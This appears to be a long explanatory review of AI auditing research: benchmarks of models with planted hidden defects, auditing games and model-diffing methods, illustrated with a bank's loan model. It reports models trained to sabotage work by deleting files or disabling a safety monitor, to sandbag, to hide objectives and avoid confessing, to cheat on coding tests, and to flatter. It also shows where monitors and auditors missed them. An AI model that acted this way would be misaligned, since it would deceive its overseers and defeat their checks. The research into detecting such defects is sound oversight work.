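Each Petri summary describes one conversation, so none of these tools provides a global summary of the target. The agent must write one itself, as its ten guesses. AuditBench therefore tests which evidence helps an automated auditor write a correct global summary, and does not show what an auditor would do with a good one.

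### Which tools helped

| Added to chat | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replies to its own messages | 35.5% |
| Basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | One output at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 20 or 100 outputs | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 20 or 100 outputs | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 20 or 100 outputs | 58.0% |
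| Petri | Summaries of 50 conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Normal and altered replies | 22.3% |

Comparing the rows for basic and automated tools comes close to testing the effect of breadth. Both kinds of tool sample outputs the same way, but the automated versions collect many at once, and success rises by 17 to 23 points. Some of that gain may come from better prompts, since a separate model writes them. Some also comes from agents often not using the basic tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it.

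How the defect was planted matters as much as the tool. Automated text completion makes a model continue raw text, so it is well suited to models that learned their defect from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models when they had the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% when they had the stricter training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations.

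Results for tools that use the model's internals were similarly split. With the milder training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models and changed it by less than a point on conversation-trained ones. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

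That average includes steering towards honesty, which did badly on every type of model. The published figures imply that the other four tools together averaged about 38% or 39%, slightly better than chat alone. Activation oracles and another form of steering did best, while feature dictionaries and the logit lens added little on any type of model. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

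### Three defects in detail

One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. In the version given the milder training on documents, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs by chat alone, eight with the feature dictionary, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with automated prefilling and automated text completion. Even on general prompts, the dictionary showed entries about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. The agent then questioned the model about policy until the bias appeared.

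The agent used the feature entries to choose what to ask the model about, and the model's answers provided the evidence of the defect. The entries alone were not enough, because a model can represent regulation without opposing it. A risk team could use a feature dictionary for the loan model in the same way. If the team found an unexpected entry about brokers, it could test whether brokers affect decisions.

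Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and no tool that used the model's internals helped. Automated user sampling, which has the model write users' messages, revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the milder training. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

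This behaviour depends on a condition, so a reading taken without that condition may show no sign of it. User sampling helped because the model supplied the condition. The bank could similarly have its loan model write application files, then count the brokers' names. A name that came up unusually often would be worth testing, although it might just be common in the training data.

The last model cheats on impossible programming problems. It writes code that returns the expected answers to the tests and presents this as a complete solution. The feature dictionary produced relevant entries, including one about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. They failed to identify the defect because they never tried an impossible problem with visible tests.

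### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. They also ran each tool without an investigator and had a language model judge whether the results contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent.

A simple model separates the reasons. Let $u$ be the chance that the agent uses the tool properly, $e$ the chance that the results then contain evidence, and $h$ the chance that the agent draws the right conclusion from it. The chance of finding the defect through the tool is

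$$u \times e \times h$$

If each of the three is 70%, the tool leads to the right answer only 34% of the time. Testing the tool alone measures $e$ but not the other two.

Agents often failed at the first step. When they could prefill the target's responses, they tended to choose openings that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Automated text completion reliably revealed the behaviours of some document-trained models, but agents with the basic version found these behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

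Agents failed at the last step with the programming model. Recognising that a clue fits a known defect is much easier than thinking of the defect from the clue. Agents also failed at this step when they had plain descriptions of the behaviour. Petri's summaries of a model that becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents wrongly answered that the defect was sycophancy.

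Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A better agent could raise $u$ and $h$ with the same tools, so the ranking of tools in AuditBench may not hold for stronger agents.

### How summaries misdirected auditors

An agent with Petri's summaries succeeded less often overall than the chat-only agent, even though it could do everything that agent could. The summaries helped with some defects. Across the four models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the agent found the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But for the models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 of 64 runs without the summaries to 37 with them.

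The main reason is that the agents explored less. Those that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only agent. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. Many of Petri's standard scenarios give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage, so its summaries contain a lot about sabotage and little about, for example, advice on animals.

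An overseer could make the same mistake with a behavioural profile. If the bank's profile had ten pages on race and sex and nothing on brokers, a reader might conclude that brokers didn't matter, even though nobody had tested whether they did. AuditBench shows this effect only for automated agents, and only for one small model.

In January 2026, a blind game with a human auditor revealed another weakness of summaries. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five versions of a Claude model. They trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor, and left two without this training. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, then produced an overall report and average scores.

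The report and the averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. For each saboteur, the auditor put the chance of deliberate sabotage above 97%.

The automated auditor had recognised nearly all of the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but lost the evidence when it combined them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations contain obvious sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, and ordinary variation between models could easily hide the difference. The evidence was also lost in the written report, because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. The published version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less, and Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs would have stood out clearly against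 it.

The auditor still needed the scores to choose which conversations to read, since nobody could have read 10,000 in two hours. A high score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful, although it does not measure sabotage. The game had one human auditor. The saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit, so both the scores and the auditor might have missed a better-concealed one.

### Models that describe their own defects

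A developer can also train a model to write a global summary of itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a small set of additional weights, the introspection adapter, that makes any of these versions describe its behaviour when asked. A typical description is that the model introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling.

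The adapter also worked on AuditBench models, which were not part of its training. According to the figures available in April 2026, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used internals. The adapter described 50 of the 56 models correctly at least occasionally.

Results on the hidden objective from the first auditing game were more mixed. Shenoy and colleagues asked a reconstruction of that game's model 100 general questions. With the adapter, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 odd behaviours, compared with two without it. But they never mentioned the objective behind those behaviours, which was to score well by exploiting errors in the scoring. In the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, activation descriptions helped agents find the objective but not significantly more of the behaviours. The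 comparison is loose because the two experiments used different base models and methods, but it suggests that an overseer may need the self-description to find out what the model does and a close look at one odd response to find out why.

The self-descriptions can also be wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven planted behaviours. The adapters missed some entirely and consistently reported false behaviours instead. The paper's own method, which also uses the data that introduced the behaviour, detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

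Introspection adapters are best at reporting what later training has added to a model. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours already present in the model they built the adapter from. The adapter reported them 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were added afterwards. For the bank, an adapter built from its current loan model would be more likely to reveal a defect introduced by the next update than one already there.

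### Games that include sound models

Every AuditBench model has a planted defect, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor accuses a sound model. A December 2025 game by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include sound models. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests (known as sandbagging), and a team of human auditors had to identify which ones.

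In the first phase, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labeled all three sound models as sandbagging. In the second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly. Random guessing would get two and a half right on average. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and so few models can't give a reliable detection rate.

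The AI Security Institute's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, sorts the methods into three classes. Methods that relied on the models' outputs mostly failed because the sandbagging models closely imitated weaker ones. Methods that read activations were more promising but raised false alarms. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. It was therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

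Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbagging models. The models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The sandbagging models' descriptions did not match what they did. An auditor could treat the higher rate as a reason to investigate, but not as a finding.

### When the model organism is unrealistic

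An auditing game's score is useful only if planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones. AuditBench's models learned their defects from a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that defects that develop during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

Some AuditBench models repeat their training material. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) examines 18,584 completions from smaller, document-trained versions based on Alibaba's Qwen model. About 15% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer without being asked to. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results came from the Llama versions. In the same discussion, another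 group reported an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench with a tool designed to find such leaks. A real model that hid its objective would probably have no training documents about that objective to repeat.

How easily a planted defect can be read depends on the training method, even when the model shows the defect equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared at a similar rate whatever the method. Four tools for reading or altering activations still gave very different results across methods, and no method consistently produced the most readable habits. Habits acquired during a normal stage of the developer's training, which is more realistic, were often among the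 hardest to read. The models all had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

These results suggest that scores from planted defects are too high, but planting a defect can also damage the model in ways that make them too low. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models with planted rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning to 46.7%. Retraining with a gentler method largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

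Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the weights of the defective model with those of the original. If $W_0$ is the original model and $W_d$ the defective one, the mixture is

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_d$$

With $q = 1$ the model has the full defect and all of the damage, and with $q = 0$ it has neither. A value in between can keep most of the defect while the model otherwise behaves normally.

A model organism can also acquire defects that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their stricter training examples contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been, which led some models to add an invented user reply to their own answers. The worst model did this in 66.3% of test responses. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained it, the rate fell to 0.6%, and they repeated their experiments. An investigator that had reported the invented replies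 would have received no credit for finding a real defect, because the benchmark counts only planted ones.

### Defects that nobody planted

Tools that do well in auditing games may not help with behaviour that arises naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) chose an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a feature dictionary because each had helped in earlier games. But none of the three helped agents predict how edits to a prompt would change the behaviour of ordinary models any better than they could from the transcript alone. This is the result that Bazzani and Mossing cited.

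This task differed from finding a hidden defect, and most of the behaviours were simple ones, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading names. Karvonen and colleagues say that more sophisticated misbehaviour might be easier to read from activations. Even so, a developer can't assume that a tool that found planted defects will explain natural ones.

A natural defect can serve as a test if a large search has already found it. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained the model on examples of each behaviour while allowing only a fraction of the trainable weights to change. They reasoned that a model would learn a behaviour more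 easily if it already had a tendency towards it.

When 5% of those weights could change, the model made false claims at 64% of the level it reached when all of them could change. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it, so the method might reveal that the loan model tends to favour some brokers without identifying which ones. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

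### What ten guesses do to the score

AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, which makes success easier than it would be in a real audit. Many language models flatter users or promote themselves, so an agent could guess some of the planted behaviours without finding evidence. If each guess had an independent 3% chance of being right by luck, at least one of the ten would be right 26% of the time. Testing an agent that has no access to the target would measure this effect. Comparisons between tools are less affected, because every agent has the same number of guesses.

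The overseer would also have to test the ten guesses, because most of them are wrong even in a successful run. The bank's risk team could check each one with matched pairs of applications. At 160 pairs per guess, enough to detect a factor that turns 5% of approvals into rejections, ten guesses would take 3,200 runs of the loan model. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound model would still fail at least one of the ten about 40% of the time, so the team would have to repeat any positive result on new files. A regulator who couldn't run the model couldn't use these tests to tell the right guess from the other nine.

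## Comparing two models

Testing ten guesses takes thousands of runs, so it would help the bank's risk team to narrow its search first. If an earlier version of the loan model passed its review, the team can start with what the latest update changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to how programmers review the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it.

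The change between two versions of a model is usually much smaller than the model itself. Developers often make a new version by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, so Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, expect it mostly to strengthen or weaken behaviour the model already had. Developers can also compare two versions without first listing the defects they suspect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison might have revealed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release.

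However, a comparison cannot reveal a defect that both models share. If both versions of the loan model approve 90% of one broker's files and 60% of similar files from everyone else, comparing them will not reveal the 30-point gap. The team could use a different model for comparison, such as the general-purpose model the bank started from or one from another developer, but this helps only if that model lacks the defect. Most experiments avoid the problem because researchers plant a defect in one model and compare it with the original.

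### Finding changes with a feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for learning a feature dictionary. It approximates an activation $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In one common version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining score $z_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is. That feature's direction, $d_i$, is a column of the decoder matrix $W_d$. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. At the end of a loan file, for example, the activation might be roughly 3.1 times a "credit assessment" direction, plus 1.4 times a "high debt" direction, plus 0.6 times a "formal letter" direction.

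Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used such a dictionary to study an effect of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

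They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out such answers. For each of the dictionary's 2.1 million features, they measured the average increase in activity,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{new}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{old}}\right]$$

and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models made their answers less misaligned.

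The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features concerned sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during its original training, and that later training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other situations. An overseer who read an explanation of one wrong answer about brakes would have little reason to suspect that the model would behave badly elsewhere.

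The feature could also serve as an early warning. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. The models' answers showed no misalignment in tests until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

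Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this audit was easy in several ways. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it with a few questions, and were studying a short, narrow period of training. When they replaced the 44 questions with the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 largest increases. But an auditor who didn't know which behaviour to measure could not have used steering to choose among those 100, and would have had to recognise the relevant features in the list.

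Looking only at features that became more active also misses part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active in the misaligned models, and that restoring them could make the models behave well again. For many of the features that worked best, suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misbehave. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

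### One dictionary for two models

A dictionary learned from one model may describe another poorly, especially if the two have different designs. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both. It reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of models A and B on the same text, computes one set of feature scores, and reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B z$$

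Each feature therefore has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A's activations, training shrinks its direction in model B. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A feature with lengths of 1.8 in model A and 0.2 in model B scores 0.9 and belongs mostly to A. Equal lengths give 0.5, which marks a shared feature.

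This training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces two errors at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and found that even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average score of only 0.89. They therefore divided the dictionary in advance, so that some features could reconstruct only model A's activations, others only model B's, and the rest both. On artificial data with known differences, this design usually found more of the true differences but also raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because an auditor can test a false alarm but not a difference that the method missed.

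One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened it, the model cited copyright as a reason not to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

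The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because the researchers already suspected the political ones from earlier work. Comparing models from different developers might also reveal defects that every version from one developer shares. But most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the results varied between training runs. Over five runs, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, American exceptionalism four times, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan only two or three times. Finding nothing about brokers in a single run would therefore be weak evidence that the two models treat brokers alike.

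A model can also have a concept even when only the other model has a feature for it. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party, for example, but has no matching direction in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses. Its example is a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in a fine-tuned model. This difference does not prove that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that nobody could steer the original model to confess.

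### Small changes between versions

Crosscoders can have more trouble with two versions of the same model than with two unrelated ones. A slight change adds little to the reconstruction error, so training tends to ignore it even if it has a large effect on behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a separate penalty for failing to reconstruct the change itself:

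$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}}\right) - \left(W_d^{\text{new}} - W_d^{\text{old}}\right) z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ is the set of feature scores with all shared features set to zero, so only the other features can account for the change. The training text includes answers written by each version, and both versions process all of it, which makes their differences easier to detect.

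Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs about baking, models with emergent misalignment, and one that had learned to like cats from lists of numbers. For each organism, they took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms and checked whether steering and example texts linked any of them to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six or fewer for earlier crosscoders.

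The researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for when they judged each feature, so the score of ten out of ten did not come from a blind audit. Kassem and colleagues also describe the result as a false positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds nothing useful, which most people would call a miss. In most settings, only the first of the three features affected the behaviour, so an auditor would often have two misleading features to rule out.

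Comparing two identical copies of Llama was a better check for false alarms. Every feature that the method had reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy. The bank would benefit from running this test before trusting a comparison of two real versions.

### Traces of training on unrelated text

A much simpler method subtracts one version's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on $N = 10{,}000$ random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

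$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[h_j^{\text{new}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{old}}(x_n)\right]$$

They then converted this average into likely words. They also steered the model by adding the average to its activations, to see what it would write. The results often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. When they steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

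An investigator agent with these results and five chances to question both models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent produced a good detailed description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The method works so well because all the training examples for these organisms share a theme. A model that favors text about cakes in every context will predict such examples better, so training adds a constant bias toward the theme. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias to test the explanation, predictions of the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

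These traces are a problem when such organisms are used to test auditing tools. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace, so real updates are probably much harder to read. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But mixing also made some models absorb less of the planted belief, so researchers have to balance realism against ensuring that the model learns the defect.

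Averaging can also hide a change that affects only a few of the loan model's inputs. If an update shifts the activations by $v$ only on one broker's files, and those files make up a fraction $p$ of the text, the average shifts by $pv$. Random web text contains none of the broker's files, so the average would not shift at all unless the training also changed the activations on unrelated text.

Kocher and colleagues kept the information from each position instead of averaging it away. At every position in a reference text, a language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. For token $v$ after context $x$, the difference between the two versions is

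$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Their method lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts how often each token makes the list. It needs the models' logits but not their activations. It outperformed Minder and colleagues' method even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated to the planted subject.

It also produced clues about the hidden objective used in the first auditing game with a language model. On a reconstruction of that model, the most frequent tokens included "chocolate", which matched its habit of adding chocolate to recipes, and several forms of "AI", which fitted the common theme of AI scoring systems. The frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted habits. But the researchers already had the full list of habits when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only the token "Hindi"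 would not know that the model avoids English loanwords in Hindi answers.

The reference text also affected which habits appeared. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour tokens, which matched a habit of adding colour words to Spanish answers. Mathematics problems revealed a habit of writing probabilities as odds. The risk team should therefore compare its two versions on real loan files from every broker, rather than on text from the web.

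### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its activations. An auditor with both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other without choosing any text at all. For one weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits the difference into separate parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

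Each part responds to one direction in its input, $v_i$, and writes to one direction in its output, $u_i$. The stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, measures how many parts matter. If the sizes $\sigma_i$ are 5, 1 and 0.5, the stable rank is 1.05, so the change is almost entirely in the first part.

In AuditBench models, most of these stable ranks lie between 1 and 2. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this to isolate planted behaviour. The method keeps only the largest part of each change, adds it to the original model, and questions the resulting model. The hope is that the largest part contains the planted behaviour, while the smaller parts come from later training not to confess it.

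In one test, the truncated models answered 15 general questions that invited them to admit to odd habits. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the defect. It succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned their defect from documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time on those that had learned it from conversations. The scores on document-trained models are similar to or higher than those of AuditBench's best tool for such models, but that tool was paired with a weaker agent and had no access to the original model.

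The contrast probably arises because removing the training against confession can restore a confession only if the model would have made one without it, and the conversation-trained models rarely confessed even before that training. AuditBench also suits the method because each model has a single planted behaviour and its fine-tuning restricts how the weights can change. On the model with 52 planted habits, keeping only the first part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of the habits.

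*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also tests a method that uses output probabilities instead of weights. The method exaggerates the differences between the logits of the fine-tuned model and those of a reference model, so that words the fine-tuned model has learned to suppress appear in its answers. It matches the results of the weight method and works without the original model if a copy with safety instructions serves as the reference.

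### Putting the difference into words

A list of tokens or directions still has to be interpreted. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed, much like the introspection adapters tested on AuditBench. They made 4,760 versions of a model that each talked about a particular topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the extra weights on 4,660 of these versions and tested them on the other 100.

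The test versions named their hidden topics without seeing the code. Their answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking a version about its topic without the extra weights scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. A comparison can therefore reveal conditional behaviour even if the condition never occurs.

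The loan model would be a harder case. The question was about the hidden topic, so the answers did not reveal the trigger. Extra weights trained to name hidden topics were nearly useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. To detect favouritism towards a broker, the bank might need many training examples of models with similar kinds of favouritism.

The systems that describe activations in words can also describe a difference between activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first checked that adding and subtracting activations gives meaningful results. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and looked for "queen" in the description. Over thousands of such analogies, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the right word.

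They then compared models that conceal a secret word with the original models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the concealing models and worked best at tokens before the user's message, so no one had to find a revealing question or have the models answer one. But the word "book" appeared in descriptions of nearly all the models, including those with a different secret, so a single mention of a word would be poor evidence that it is the secret.

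The results were weaker for emergent misalignment, which is a general tendency with no single word to find. The table shows average grades, from 1 to 5, for an agent's account of what three models had learned. The agent in the last column saw no activations but could send five prompts to both versions.

| Bad advice in training | Average activation difference | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Prompts only |
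|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

Most descriptions from the autoencoder began with the format of the text, such as an article with practical tips, and mentioned the subject only briefly or not at all. The agent then treated the format as the main finding. Further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that mentioned the model's own secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for one small model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for another.

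### Comparing what two models write

A bank that rents its model from a developer may have no access to activations, weights or logits, but it can still send the same files to both versions and compare the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relying on answers alone loses much, using 1,000 real messages from chatbot users.

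In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences. Another language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The other method passes both sets of answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, and finds the features that are active more often for one version's answers. Both methods use only the answers of the models being compared, not their internals.

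Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on 500 other messages. A hypothesis $h$ has a frequency, the share of pairs in which the behaviour appears, and an accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis points to the right model:

$$f(h) = \frac{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. A person who read 50 random pairs of answers would have an 18% chance of seeing no harmful advice.

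The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the simple one produced descriptions that were easier to use. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that the newer version presented information in tables, while the dictionary method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Both descriptions were correct, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A risk team will usually want the first description, although the second might help an engineer find a formatting fault.

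A language model can also find patterns in pairs that differ only by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) deals with this by splitting the prompts into separate sets. A language model generates a hypothesis from about 20 pairs in one set, and a statistical test then checks it on another. The bank could likewise form hypotheses from one month's applications and test them on the next month's.

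### Agents that choose their own questions

A fixed set of prompts will miss any behaviour it doesn't bring out. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an investigator agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, and decides what to ask next. In each run, the agent has up to ten turns and can request five answers to a prompt from each model. It must start by assuming that the models are identical and report a difference only if the evidence is strong. The agent ran 50 times on each pair of models, starting from different prompts.

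On real models, this produced nearly 50 findings per pair, many of them about style. A more serious finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to its refusals of requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them only if the user had referred to self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference.

Google DeepMind measured how much the agent finds by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. For example, one copy replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent got half its score for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the condition. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour, although this may depend on the examples. In the bank's case, an agent might report that the new version approves more doubtful applications without noticing that they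 all came from one broker.

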